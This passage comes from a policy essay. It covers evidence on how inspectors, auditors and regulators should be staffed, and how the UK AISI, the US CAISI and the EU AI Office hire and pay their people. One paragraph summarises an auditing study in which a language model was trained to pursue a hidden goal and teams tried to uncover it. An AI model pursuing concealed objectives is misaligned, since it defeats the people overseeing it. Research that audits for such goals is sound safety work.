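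Differences between investigators also do harm that a count of violations doesn't measure. Manufacturers and investigators told Macher and colleagues that companies avoided improving their processes because they could defend an unchanged process by pointing out that the last investigator had approved it. Stricter rules would make inspectors more consistent but prevent them from using what they know. Kang and Silveira estimated that removing regulators' discretion would make it more expensive to enforce water-quality rules in California.

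### Factory auditors and who pays them

Clothing, toy and electronics brands hire private auditors to check whether their suppliers use child labour, lock fire exits or underpay staff. Short, Toffel and Hugill (*Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, 2016) analysed 16,795 of these audits, which one large firm carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. They compared audits of the same factory, so lasting differences between factories could not distort the results.

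An average audit reported 6.5 violations. If the team included somebody who had audited the factory before, it reported about 6.2, or 4 percent fewer. Short and colleagues allowed for the fact that factories tend to have fewer violations at each successive audit, whoever carries it out.

Teams reported slightly more violations when their best-trained member had taken more courses. Each extra course added 0.14 violations, or about one for every seven courses. Reported violations also rose with length of service at the firm, but by less each year, levelling off at around nine years. A graduate degree made no detectable difference, but 87 percent of the teams had nobody with a master's degree, so the data could easily have missed a modest benefit. All-male teams reported fewer violations than all-female or mixed ones, possibly because the workers in these factories were mostly women and talked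 more openly to female auditors.

Auditors reported 0.6 fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid for the audit than when the buyer paid. This was twice the difference that a returning auditor made.

These figures count the faults auditors recorded, and an auditor who records every trivial fault is not necessarily better than one who concentrates on serious hazards. Esther Duflo and colleagues addressed this problem in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), a two-year experiment with polluting factories in Gujarat, India. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund, and sent engineers to repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories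 later polluted less.

The auditors in the two groups had the same kind of training, so Duflo and colleagues could attribute the improvement to the new incentives. This is better evidence than the drug-factory or supply-chain studies, because factories were assigned to the new arrangement at random and somebody checked the auditors' findings against the true values. It also suggests that a state can waste good technical skills by letting firms choose their own auditors.

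### Repeat visits and product recalls

Later recalls are another way to judge an inspection without relying on the inspector's own report. In *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017) studied FDA inspections of medical device factories. The risk of a recall was 21 percent higher after an investigator's second visit to a factory than after the first, and 57 percent higher after the third. The study used 4,767 inspections and 2,863 recalls over seven years, according to *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017) by INFORMS, the journal's publisher.

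Suppose 100 factories are each inspected by an investigator visiting for the first time, and 10 of them recall a product within a year. If the investigators were on their second visit, about 12 would, and on their third, 15 or 16. Most factories would have no recall in any of these cases, so a familiar investigator is weak evidence that a particular device is dangerous. But the difference adds up over thousands of factories. INFORMS reported that rotating investigators could prevent about 100 recalls a year for $800,000 in extra travel, or $8,000 per recall.

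That estimate assumes the repeat visits caused the extra recalls. The FDA might instead have sent the same people back to factories where it already suspected problems. The study's online appendix reduces this concern somewhat, because a factory's recent recalls and previous inspection result only weakly predicted how often its investigator had been there before. The figure for third visits is also less certain than the one for second visits, since the data included 171 third visits and 1,285 second visits.

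Returning investigators were about as likely as newcomers to call for official action, but their conclusions predicted recalls less reliably. Recalls were less likely after a good result from an investigator on a first visit to a factory, but good results from returning investigators were not a reliable sign of this.

According to the appendix, the extra risk came from consecutive visits by the same investigator. If another investigator had inspected the factory in between, the returning investigator's earlier visits were associated with fewer recalls. Perhaps familiarity with a factory is useful as long as somebody else regularly inspects it too. An investigator's experience at other factories had almost no effect on recalls, which fits poorly with the large effect of recent practice that Macher and colleagues found. The two studies measured different outcomes in different industries, and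 it isn't clear which result would apply to AI.

### Fresh eyes within the same field

Jin and Lee (2018), in *A Tale of Repetition*, studied inspections of Florida restaurants from 2003 to 2010 and found that inspectors new to a restaurant reported 27 percent more violations than returning ones. Part of the gap arose because restaurants learned what their usual inspector cared about and fixed it. After allowing for inspectors' different standards, they still found that a new inspector reported 13 to 18 percent more violations than the previous inspector had on a second visit. They concluded that inspectors probably pay closer attention the first time.

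Neither explanation requires the inspectors to be corrupt or incompetent, and Jin and Lee ruled out regulatory capture as the cause. An AI developer that knows an evaluation body's usual tests could likewise fix the problems those tests detect and neglect others.

On this evidence, a regulator should keep officials in one field for years but change which firms they inspect, or at least send someone else between two visits by the same inspector. A new inspector at a Florida restaurant still knew about kitchens, and a new FDA investigator still knew about medical devices, but neither had a history with the particular firm. None of this supports moving officials from one subject to another, as Whitehall and Japan's old nuclear regulator did every two or three years.

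Rotating officials within a field is harder when there are few firms. The FDA could move its investigators among thousands of factories, while a body that tests frontier AI deals with a handful of developers. It could still change who leads the tests of each new model, or have a second team repeat some of them.

Better tools can achieve almost as much as new staff. Florida gave its restaurant inspectors a handheld device that reminded them of about 1,000 possible violations. Jin and Lee (2014), in *Inspection technology, detection, and compliance*, found that inspectors then detected 11 percent more violations. A checklist works well when people already know what can go wrong, so it would probably help less with an AI model that behaves in new ways.

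Experts' results also depend on how much time they have, as suggested by research on patent examiners, the specialists who decide whether an invention is new enough to deserve a patent. Mark Lemley and Bhaven Sampat found in *Examiner Characteristics and Patent Office Outcomes* (2012) that more experienced examiners cited fewer earlier inventions and granted more patents. The cause may be time pressure rather than experience itself. Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman (2017) followed individual examiners through promotions that gave them less time for each application, and found that they then searched less thoroughly and granted more patents. The extra patents were of below-average quality. An organisation that expects its experts to work faster as they gain experience may lose much of the benefit of that experience.

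### Specialist and generalist inspectors at the FDA

Until 2017 the FDA organised its inspectors by district. That year its new commissioner, Scott Gottlieb, had them specialise in a type of product, such as medicines, medical devices or food, according to Food Safety News' *New FDA commissioner reassigns inspectors by specialty* (2017). The change could have provided a direct test of the value of specialist inspectors.

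Citeline's *Dietary Supplement Sector Warnings Jump With FDA 'Program Alignment'* reported that warning letters to companies that make or sell dietary supplements rose by more than 30, to 81, during the year of the change. Some in the industry had complained that inspectors who didn't know the rules for supplements were applying the rules for drugs or ordinary food. Inspectors who knew the right rules may have found problems that others had missed. But the figures cover one industry in one year, with no comparison group, and a new commissioner may have wanted more enforcement anyway.

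The FDA is now reconsidering how far its inspectors should specialise. In *Inspectorate Reorganization 2.0 Flip Flop* (2025), Lachman Consultants described a plan to reverse the 2017 change and suggested that it might make sense after staff cuts, because generalist inspectors can cover whichever product needs them. Gingery (2025) reported in *'Simple Reform' Not A Step Back From Program Alignment* that Elizabeth Miller, who runs the FDA's inspections, denied the plan was a step back from specialisation. In *Investing in FDA's Inspectional Enterprise* (2026), Miller and her colleague Zeta wrote that the new model was "not a move to generalists". They also wanted investigators to be able to work across product areas when needed, so the dispute is partly about what to call inspectors who do both specialist and generalist work.

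The argument for flexibility rests mainly on staff shortages. The FDA carried out 1,065 drug-factory inspections in the 2023 fiscal year, 36 percent fewer than in 2019, according to DCAT Value Chain Insights' *A Shortage of Inspectors Curtailing FDA Inspections*. Congress's audit office, GAO, found that the loss of experienced investigators was already making it harder for the agency to meet its inspection goals. Less specialised inspectors may well miss some problems, but they could catch others that would go unnoticed if no inspection took place.

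No published study appears to measure whether the 2017 change improved safety. The agency could have made such a study possible by first introducing specialist inspectors in a few randomly chosen districts.

### The heads of American federal programmes

*Testing Pendleton's Premise* (Lewis 2007), the best-known statistical study of managers, compares career officials with political appointees across 614 federal programmes under 245 bureau chiefs. The White House budget office, working with the agencies, had scored each programme from 0 to 100 using 25 to 30 yes-or-no questions about its purpose, planning, management and results.

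Lewis found that programmes under appointees scored 5 to 6 points lower than career-run programmes, after allowing for each programme's type, size and political origins. For a programme near the bottom, that is the difference between the 5th percentile and the 10th. The gap is real but modest, and many programmes under appointees did better than the average career-run programme.

Lewis then looked at the chiefs' backgrounds. Those who had worked in the bureau before running it scored 4 to 6 points higher, and every extra ten months in the post added about 2 points, though the gains shrank over time. Career chiefs had been in post for an average of 38 months, compared with 20 for Senate-confirmed appointees. Appointees tended to have slightly more education and much more experience of managing businesses. Business experience had no measurable effect, and the only measurable effect of education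 was that chiefs with a bachelor's degree scored higher than those without one. Experience in another government department did not clearly help.

This finding is a problem for both sides of the British argument. The chiefs who did well knew their bureau and had stayed there, but they had not necessarily studied its subject at university. Lord Simey's Treasury officials would fit that description, but an official newly arrived from another department would not, however much experience of government they had.

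General experience of government did help with one part of the score, the questions about whether a programme had a clear purpose and a sensible design. Chiefs who had worked in Congress or the White House scored 13 to 14 points higher on these questions, and those who had held other public-sector management jobs scored about 8 points higher. Skill with politicians is evidently useful for agreeing what a programme is for, but Lewis found no sign that it improved the results.

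These results call for caution. The scores partly measure whether a bureau can show the budget office good plans and targets, rather than how well it does its work. Presidents may also appoint outsiders to run the most difficult programmes, although Lewis tested for this and found no evidence that it distorted the estimate. When he used the budget office's broad grades, from "ineffective" to "effective", instead of the exact scores, appointees no longer did clearly worse. The effects of experience and time in post also became smaller and less certain once he allowed for differences between departments. Only about 7 percent of the programmes were regulatory.

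Programmes whose chiefs served fixed terms scored 11 to 12 points higher than other programmes, about twice the gap between programmes run by career officials and those run by appointees. Few chiefs had fixed terms, and their bureaus may have been unusual in other ways, so the result is a reason to study fixed terms further but doesn't prove that they work.

"Appointee" is also a broad category, covering people as different as a scientist whom a president recruits to run a laboratory and a campaign worker who receives a post as a reward. In a later study of 1,016 programmes, *The Consequences of Presidential Patronage for Federal Agency Performance*, Gallo and Lewis (2010) found that programmes run by people from the president's campaign or party were among those with lower scores.

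### Managers in Nigeria, India and hospitals

*Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery* (2018), by Imran Rasul and Daniel Rogger, examines how much freedom officials should have. It combines independent engineers' assessments of about 4,700 Nigerian public projects with a survey of managers in the organisations responsible. Organisations whose officials had one standard deviation more autonomy (roughly the difference between an average organisation and one in the top sixth) completed 18 percent more of the work. Those whose managers relied one standard deviation more on monitoring and incentives completed 14 percent less.

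Engineers can check on site whether a well or a school exists, so this measure is more reliable than a budget office's score. But better organisations may have been given autonomy because they were already competent. The finding also concerns officials who were trying to build something. The Grenfell case is a reason not to conclude that a government should monitor its safety officials less.

Marianne Bertrand and colleagues studied India's generalist elite, the Indian Administrative Service, in *The Glittering Prizes* (2020). The service promotes mainly by seniority and retires its officers at a fixed age, so those who join when they are older have little chance of reaching the top. In a survey, people who dealt with the officers rated these late entrants as less effective, and the government was also more likely to suspend them. The difference shrank when the government raised the retirement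 age, which gave more officers a chance of the top jobs.

Generalists therefore respond to the prospect of promotion, but the comparison does not show whether specialists would have done better in their posts, because every officer in it belonged to the same service. Ratings by other people may also reflect an officer's reputation more than their results. Still, the finding supports Slater's view that rewards shape what officials do. If an evaluation body's best researchers cannot be promoted without giving up research, some of them will probably lose interest or leave.

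Few studies compare leaders who trained in their organisation's subject with leaders who did not, and the best known is about hospitals. In *Physician-leaders and Hospital Performance* (2011), Amanda Goodall examined the 100 highest-ranked American hospitals in each of three specialties. Hospitals run by doctors scored about 25 percent higher on quality than those run by other managers. Doctors may lead hospitals better because they understand the work, or because they can recruit other good doctors. But a famous hospital can also attract a famous doctor to run it, and Goodall said the comparison could not show which was the cause.

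Katharina Janke, Carol Propper and Raffaella Sadun used a better test for cause and effect, following chief executives of English public hospitals as they moved between jobs and looking for changes in waiting times, finances, deaths and other results. They found little evidence that the individual in charge made a difference. The chief executives often left after a few years and had to work within national rules, so perhaps none had the time or freedom to change much. The head of a small new laboratory probably has more influence, particularly over hiring.

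### What turnover does

In the 2021–22 financial year, 13.6 percent of British civil servants left the service or moved to another department, the highest rate in at least a decade, according to the Institute for Government's *Whitehall Monitor*. The figure leaves out moves within a department, so it understates how often a given post gets a new holder. In 2019 the institute estimated that excessive turnover cost up to £74 million a year in recruitment, training and lost productivity. Grama and Thomas wrote in 2025 that turnover was highest at senior levels, where it kept officials from building relationships with outside experts.

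Those figures measure how much officials move and what it costs to replace them, but not whether policy gets worse. *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (2022), by Mitra Akhtari, Diana Moreira and Laura Trucco, comes closer. It compares Brazilian towns where the mayor's party narrowly lost an election with towns where it narrowly won. The two groups were otherwise very similar, because a few votes had decided the result. New parties replaced many officials, including school staff, and pupils' test scores fell by 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 47th or 48th.

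A new party changes more than staff, but scores did not fall at schools in the same towns that were outside the mayor's control. This suggests that disruption in the town's own schools caused the drop. The effect on each child was small, but it reached every pupil in those schools. It came from ordinary staff changes, with no scandal or disaster to investigate.

Moving people can also improve their work if the moves reward good performance. *Making Moves Matter* (2019), by Adnan Khan, Asim Khwaja and Benjamin Olken, describes a two-year experiment with 525 property tax inspectors in Pakistan. The inspectors who performed best chose their next posting first, and the growth in tax revenue rose by 30 to 41 percent. A tax inspector in a new district still does the same job, so most of what they know still applies. Tax revenue is also easy to count, whereas a safety regulator that ranked its staff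 by the number of faults they reported might get many reports of trivial faults.

### The revolving door

Staff who expect to work in industry later may be lenient towards possible employers. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found evidence of this among American patent examiners in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018). Examiners granted over 10% more patents to firms that later hired them than to other firms. They were also lenient towards firms that did not hire them but where they might have hoped to work. The leniency was most noticeable in years when the firms were hiring.

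Other inventors cited the extra patents less often, which suggests that these patents were worse than average. This is evidence against the innocent explanation that examiners join firms whose applications are unusually good. The study is especially relevant to AI because patent examiners, like model testers, make technical judgements that few outsiders can check.

The prospect of a job outside government can also make officials tougher, because employers want people who have shown skill at the work. Ed deHaan and colleagues tested this in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), which followed 336 lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission through 284 accounting cases. Lawyers who later joined firms that defended the commission's targets had, on the whole, pursued their cases more aggressively than those who stayed. There were some signs of the opposite among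 lawyers in the Washington office.

It is hard to tell how much of this came from ambition, because talented lawyers probably win more cases and get more job offers even if they never think about their next employer. The finding does count against the assumption that everyone who leaves for industry was lenient with it beforehand.

David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi reached a similar conclusion about American bank regulators in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014). Using many published CVs, they found that more regulators left for the private sector when enforcement was intense. If banks had been rewarding leniency, more would probably have left when enforcement was weak. Banks may have needed people who understood the rules, although that would give regulators a reason to make the rules complicated. The best-educated regulators also tended to leave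 sooner, so an agency that hires highly qualified people may end up training them for industry.

The patent examiners and the securities lawyers may have behaved differently because a lawyer who wins a difficult case in court has a public record to show employers, whereas an examiner who rejects a weak application gets little credit. If that explanation is right, a testing body could reduce the danger by publicly crediting staff who do good technical work, and by keeping staff out of decisions about firms they are discussing jobs with. Nobody has tested these measures on people who evaluate AI models.

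### Why there is so little evidence on new technology

Hardly any studies measure how well officials oversee a fast-changing technology. Patent examiners deal with new inventions, but they compare them with earlier ones under fairly stable rules and don't have to predict whether an invention will be dangerous. Inspectors of the drug factories, restaurants and device makers worked from established rules and could usually recognise a violation on sight. An AI tester may have to decide what counts as a dangerous ability before measuring it.

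AI changes so quickly that it is harder to judge how useful old experience is. Ball, Siemsen and Shah's data covered seven years, and an investigator's knowledge of device factories from the first year was probably still useful in the last. At the rate AISI reported in 2026, the length of cyber task the best models can finish would double about 17 times in seven years, and few tests from the first year would still be difficult enough to be useful. Long service may matter less in AI oversight, or it may matter more because only people who have followed the changes can tell what is new.

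There are also too few cases. Even if nothing else varied, a researcher would need over a thousand audits by each type of team to have a good chance of detecting a difference like the one between 6.5 and 6.2 violations. A body that tested 30 models a year would take about 75 years to complete that many audits.

Experiments with known answers would need far fewer cases. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's internal workings and training data found the goal, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, did not find it. The experiment compared kinds of access, but a government could use the same method to compare teams of machine-learning researchers with teams that also included a biologist,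 a security engineer or an experienced inspector from another industry.

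## How AI evaluation bodies have been staffed since 2023

No government seems to have compared generalists with specialists before hiring its own AI testers. Britain, the United States and the EU each set up a body quickly and hired through whatever routes their public-sector employment rules allowed, so the mix of staff probably reflects those rules more than any theory of who tests AI best.

### A taskforce under an outside investor

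The British body began in spring 2023 as a taskforce that ministers modelled on the country's Covid vaccine unit, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist, had run the vaccine unit and reported to the Prime Minister. Rishi Sunak chose Ian Hogarth to lead the AI taskforce. Hogarth was a technology investor who had recently warned in the *Financial Times* about a race towards "God-like AI". He later wrote that the science department employed one full-time frontier AI researcher when he arrived.

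The UK's AI taskforce had £100 million of public money to spend and soon hired well-known researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In November 2023 it became a permanent institute, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), and kept the design that AISI describes as a "startup in the government". Researchers pursue their own ideas, publish papers and have plenty of computing power, while policy and operations staff deal with the rest of Whitehall. AISI receives £66 million a year. By June 2026 it had about 200 staff, more than 100 of them technical, according to its job advert *Director AISI*.

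AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had led research teams at both OpenAI and DeepMind, according to his *Why I joined AISI*. Its research director in mid-2026, Chris Summerfield, was an Oxford neuroscientist who had also worked at DeepMind. Xander Davies, who leads researchers trying to break the safeguards on commercial models, was 25 when he appeared in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). In an ordinary department, an official of that age would more likely be drafting papers for someone else's approval than leading a team.

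### Hiring without open competition

British departments normally have to appoint people on merit after a fair and open competition. The Civil Service Commission, which the government created in 1855 to end patronage, enforces this rule. In 2024 AISI told the Commission that the people it wanted were used to starting work about a week after applying.

Under section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act, the Commission can exempt an appointment from open competition if the needs of the civil service justify it. According to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), AISI argued that its goal was urgent and that the rest of government lacked the necessary skills. In response, the Commission piloted "class approvals", which cover a type of job instead of one person. AISI could hire a small number of people this way, provided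 the role was of an approved type and candidates passed several technical and behavioural interviews.

AISI had to report regularly on how it used the exceptions, and the Commission monitored it. The Commission expanded the pilot and allowed the department more exceptions, and has since offered the same arrangement to other organisations. The Commission also publishes every exception it approves at Pay Band 2 (director grade) and above, but most researchers are too junior to appear on that list.

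The interviews protect well against hiring people who can't do the work, but less well against a small circle of researchers hiring people they already know, which is closer to what Northcote and Trevelyan complained about in 1854. The Civil Service Commission considers the pilot a success, but its account omits how many people AISI hired, how quickly, and how they performed. The pilot is good evidence that a government can hire specialists fast without a new law, but it provides no evidence that they were better than the people an open competition would have produced.

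AISI still advertises posts. Selection for *Misuse Red Team*, a post that closed in September 2026, could involve up to six stages, including a research interview, a technical test and a final interview with senior leaders. Non-technical staff take part in the discussions. AISI can hire people of any nationality, which matters in a field where much of the talent is American or Chinese.

### Pay above Whitehall and below the companies

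Most of AISI's offers to researchers and engineers fall between £65,000 and £145,000 a year. AISI reaches these figures within civil service pay rules by adding a "technical allowance" to an ordinary salary. At the top level, the base salary is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395. The employer's pension contribution of 28.97 percent applies only to the base, so it comes to about £21,600 at that level, compared with £28,970 for a director on a salary of £100,000.

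AISI hires at junior, senior, staff and principal levels, so a good researcher can apparently get a raise without becoming a manager. This avoids one of the problems the Fulton Committee complained about, that specialists had to leave their specialism to advance.

AI companies pay far more than AISI. The Star reported that many AISI staff had turned down multimillion-dollar packages for what some called a government "tour of duty". The top of AISI's normal pay range is about $195,000, and a $2 million package would be about ten times that. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, nevertheless judge that AISI has succeeded in bringing top technical people into government. People evidently join for reasons other than money, such as access to several companies' unreleased models.

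The phrase "tour of duty" suggests that many staff expect to leave. AISI has 100 or so technical staff, so it has to replace about 50 a year if they stay for two years on average, or 25 if they stay for four. Annual turnover of about 50 percent would be far above the civil service's 13.6 percent in 2021–22, and would leave few people who remember how earlier models behaved.

### Who has led AISI

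AISI's first director, Ollie Ilott, was a generalist. He had worked on Brexit, run the strategy team in the Cabinet Office's Covid taskforce and been a deputy principal private secretary in Downing Street, according to his official biography, *Ollie Ilott*. In August 2025 he became the science department's interim director general for AI, which put him above the institute he had been running. A year later the government chose him to lead the AI Taskforce (Civil Service World, *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce*, 2026).

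Adam Beaumont, who replaced him at AISI in autumn 2025, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* interpreted the appointment as a sign that AISI would concentrate on national security. Beaumont had led an AI research laboratory and advised on defence policy, so he fitted both of the old categories, specialist and generalist. He returned to GCHQ in August 2026.

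In June 2026 AISI advertised for two people to run it as equals. The Director would handle policy, national security and operations, and a Chief Research Officer would handle the science.

| | Director | Chief Research Officer |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of AI | A strong understanding, or proof of being able to acquire one quickly | A significant body of original research on frontier AI |
| Salary | £100,000 to £162,500 | £230,000 to £240,000 |
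| Expected minimum stay | 3 years | 1 year |

The specialist would therefore earn at least £67,500 more than the Director, their equal partner. The Director's salary is roughly what the government pays directors elsewhere. *Cabinet Office offers up to £163k for AI innovation director* (Civil Service World, 2026) reports almost the same maximum for a post promoting the use of AI across departments. Competition from AI companies has raised pay for research experience but not for experience in running government.

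One year is a very short time to direct a research programme. The AI Security Institute's advert *Chief Research Officer* makes clear that the expected length of stay isn't binding in either case, and a research leader may well stay longer. But AISI seems to have accepted that it could not ask a leading researcher to stay for three years.

By August, Henry de Zoete was Director. His career fits neither Bridges's model of an official nor Balogh's. According to his official biography, *Henry De Zoete*, he had been a special adviser at the education department, co-founded a company that switched people's energy suppliers, and invested in more than a hundred start-ups. As Sunak's adviser on AI in 2023 and 2024, he led the work that set up AISI. He had political experience and several years' involvement in AI policy, but no career in research.

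UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported that Nate Burnikell became chief strategy officer at the same time. He is a generalist by training who joined through the Fast Stream, the civil service's graduate scheme, and worked on Covid, supply chains and housing for Ukrainian refugees. According to *Nate Burnikell*, he was head of safety in 2023 at the taskforce that became AISI, and later ran the research unit, where he set research strategy and led the technical teams.

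Of the people working in AI oversight, Burnikell and Ilott come closest to the specialised administrators that Fulton wanted. Burnikell's career also shows that a generalist can be put in charge of specialist researchers and keep the job, but it does not show whether a researcher would have chosen better projects.

De Zoete and Burnikell, the two directors who signed November's letter to the Prime Minister, both came from the policy side, so they did not provide the balance between science and administration that AISI had advertised in June. In October, AISI was inviting expressions of interest in the post of research director.

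Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, was the most visible link between the two sides. She had led an AI governance team at OpenAI, and from August 2025 she was also the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. She reported directly to him and to the science secretary and divided her time between Downing Street and AISI, according to *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI Adviser* (2025). A finding could therefore reach the Prime Minister through somebody who knew how the researchers had produced it, but AISI had only part of her time.

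Leung gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons. She became AISI's vice-chair and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution. The government promised to name a new adviser to the Prime Minister "in due course" (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). An arrangement that depends on one unusually well-connected person is hard to continue after that person leaves.

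AISI has had three directors in about three years, close to the rate of turnover that Fulton's committee criticised. This may have done less damage than it would in an ordinary department, because Ilott was promoted to a post that still covered AISI and de Zoete had helped to create the institute.

### A small American centre inside a standards agency

The US AI Safety Institute started around the same time as the British one but with far less money. Its parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is a laboratory agency of about 3,000 people that works mainly on measurement. TIME described the institute's offices in Maryland and Colorado as mouldy.

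The first director of the US AI Safety Institute, Elizabeth Kelly, was a lawyer and White House economic adviser. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, had led research at OpenAI on making language models follow human intentions. Like Britain's AISI, the institute therefore paired someone who knew government with someone who knew the models. Kelly left in February 2025, soon after the change of administration. In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and act as industry's "primary point of contact" in the federal government (NIST (2025)).

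That role could make capture more likely, because a body that companies go through to reach the government has a reason to stay on good terms with them. The role also gives CAISI regular contact with developers, which it needs because it has no legal powers over them.

CAISI's leadership has been less stable than AISI's. Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration, took over in April 2026 and resigned in July. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* counted this as the second leadership change in three months. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would run the centre temporarily.

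Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, has both technical training and experience of managing a large organisation. But he was sworn in at NIST only on 30 June, according to ANSI's *Movers and Shakers* (2026), and within weeks he was responsible for the whole agency and for CAISI. The leaders of Japan's old nuclear regulator were overstretched in the same way.

Lower-level staff have kept working through these changes. The centre, which NIST's website now also calls CAISSI, is asking for public comments until February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people do dangerous things (NIST). Standards agencies normally publish drafts and invite comments. This brings in outside knowledge that a small staff lacks, but it is slow for a technology that changes every few months.

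CAISI was due to receive about $10 million in 2026, according to The Star. The ordinary federal pay scale stops just below $200,000, so $10 million would pay for about 50 people at that salary, with nothing left for pensions or computing. AISI's £66 million is worth almost nine times as much. The two bodies' pay ceilings are nearly the same in dollars, so CAISI's disadvantage is mainly in how many people it can afford.

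### Career officials and contract specialists in Brussels

The EU AI Office has the strongest legal powers of the three and the most conventional staffing. The Commission created it in 2024, largely from an existing directorate in its digital department. Its first head, Lucilla Sioli, is an economist who had worked at the Commission since 1997. She knew how EU law is made and who has to agree to it, which was useful when the Office began preparing guidelines and a code of practice under the new AI Act. The Commission also created the post of lead scientific adviser.

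The Commission planned for the Office to have about 140 staff, including lawyers, economists, policy officials and technology specialists. Not all of them supervise frontier models, because some of its units fund research and robotics or promote the use of AI.

It hired many of its technology specialists as contract agents, EU employees with lower status than permanent officials. They normally have to be EU citizens, and basic pay for the graduate grade starts at around €4,000 a month, before allowances. They can usually stay for no more than six years in total, though many researchers would want to leave sooner anyway. The greater risk is that specialists who can't expect a career at the Commission will have less influence than the officials who can, as the Fulton Committee found in Britain.

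The Office can call on a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts, who serve renewable two-year terms, for expertise its own staff lack. Under Article 68 of the AI Act, they must have up-to-date expertise and be independent of any company that provides AI systems. Their role goes beyond being "on tap" because they can send the Office a formal alert, without being asked, when they think a model poses a risk across the EU.

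The panel's members have other jobs, so they can't replace full-time testers. In 2025 the Commission also invited bids for about €9 million of outside technical help with evaluations, on subjects such as cyber-attacks and chemical and biological risks. The Office needs enough specialists of its own to specify and judge outside advice, something Britain's housing department could not do before the Grenfell fire.

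| | AISI | CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head's background | Political adviser, entrepreneur and investor | Engineering professor and dean, acting while also running NIST | Economist and career official (first head) |
| Technical staff | Over 100 of about 200 | Fewer than AISI | Part of a planned staff of about 140 |
| Length of service | Fixed period for people hired by exception; 3 years expected of the Director | No fixed term for the head; the last one stayed 3 months | Permanent for officials, up to 6 years for contract agents |
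| Pay | Mostly £65,000 to £145,000 for technical staff | Ordinary federal scale stops just below $200,000 | From about €4,000 a month for graduate contract agents |
| Budget | £66 million a year | About $10 million in 2026 | Part of the Commission's budget |

### Should the state hire from the companies it tests?

The best reason to hire from AI companies is that much of the relevant knowledge exists nowhere else. AISI has no right to learn how a developer trained its model. The Star reported that AISI's researchers do not receive this information, although AISI claims "privileged access" to companies' development approaches. Someone who has trained such models can guess what a developer probably did and which shortcuts it may have taken, and is more likely to know where to look than an academic who has only used the finished product.

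That knowledge goes out of date, probably faster than the FDA investigators' did, so a body that wants to stay current has to keep hiring new people and accept that some will leave.

The most obvious objection is that testers have personal ties to the companies whose models they test. AISI's red team includes former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, and it sends its findings to those three companies. Its researchers may also work on projects with outside teams from Anthropic and OpenAI. A tester may therefore have to report a serious fault in the work of a friend or a possible employer. The prospect of an industry job seems to have made patent examiners lenient, but generally not securities lawyers.

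Shared assumptions are harder to deal with, because they don't disappear when somebody sells their shares or cuts off contact with old colleagues. In March 2024 VentureBeat reported that some NIST staff had threatened to resign over Christiano's expected appointment. They feared that his links to effective altruism, a movement with many supporters in AI safety, would compromise the agency's objectivity, but the appointment went ahead.

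The risks that AISI tests for, such as biological weapons, cyber-attacks and loss of control over AI, are much the same as those in the leading companies' own safety policies. This could be because well-informed people agree on what is most dangerous, but it could equally be because people with the same background have overlooked the same things. Experienced inspectors from aviation or medicine would be more likely to raise this question, although hiring a few of them would not settle it.

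Generalists also have ties to AI companies, so keeping out company staff would not remove those ties. Kelly, a lawyer and policy adviser, later joined Anthropic. Sunak became a part-time adviser to the company in October 2025 and said he would give his pay to charity. A ban on hiring researchers from industry would have prevented neither move, and would have left AISI without its chief scientist.

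### Conflict-of-interest rules

Most of the rules that apply to these bodies are general rules for public servants. British officials must declare financial interests that could conflict with their work. After leaving, they need permission for some outside jobs, particularly if they dealt with the new employer while in government or saw its competitors' commercial secrets. Both conditions could easily apply to someone who has tested several companies' unreleased models. The department can impose a waiting period or forbid lobbying. A researcher who expects a long gap without pay may decide not to join.

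American law is stricter about officials who are still in their posts. An official who is negotiating a job with a company commits a crime by working on a specific matter that affects the company's finances. A separate law permanently bars former officials from representing anyone before the government on specific matters they personally handled. Neither law stops a tester from being lenient with a company that they hope will later offer them a job.

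EU officials must tell their institution about any job they take within two years of leaving, and the institution can forbid it. For a year after leaving, senior officials may not lobby their former colleagues on subjects they were responsible for. Members of the AI Office's scientific panel must publish their declarations of interests.

The best-known conflict of interest at AISI is Hogarth's. He was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined, when the company was worth around $4 billion. As of May 2026, Anthropic could soon be worth $900 billion, so the sale may have cost him a fortune. The sale is strong evidence that he took the conflict seriously, but it is less useful as a model because few candidates would agree to do the same. Hogarth also co-founded the investment firm Plural, which he has moved out of Britain, according to City AM's *AI Safety Institute*,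 so there is still reason to check what the chair's firm invests in.

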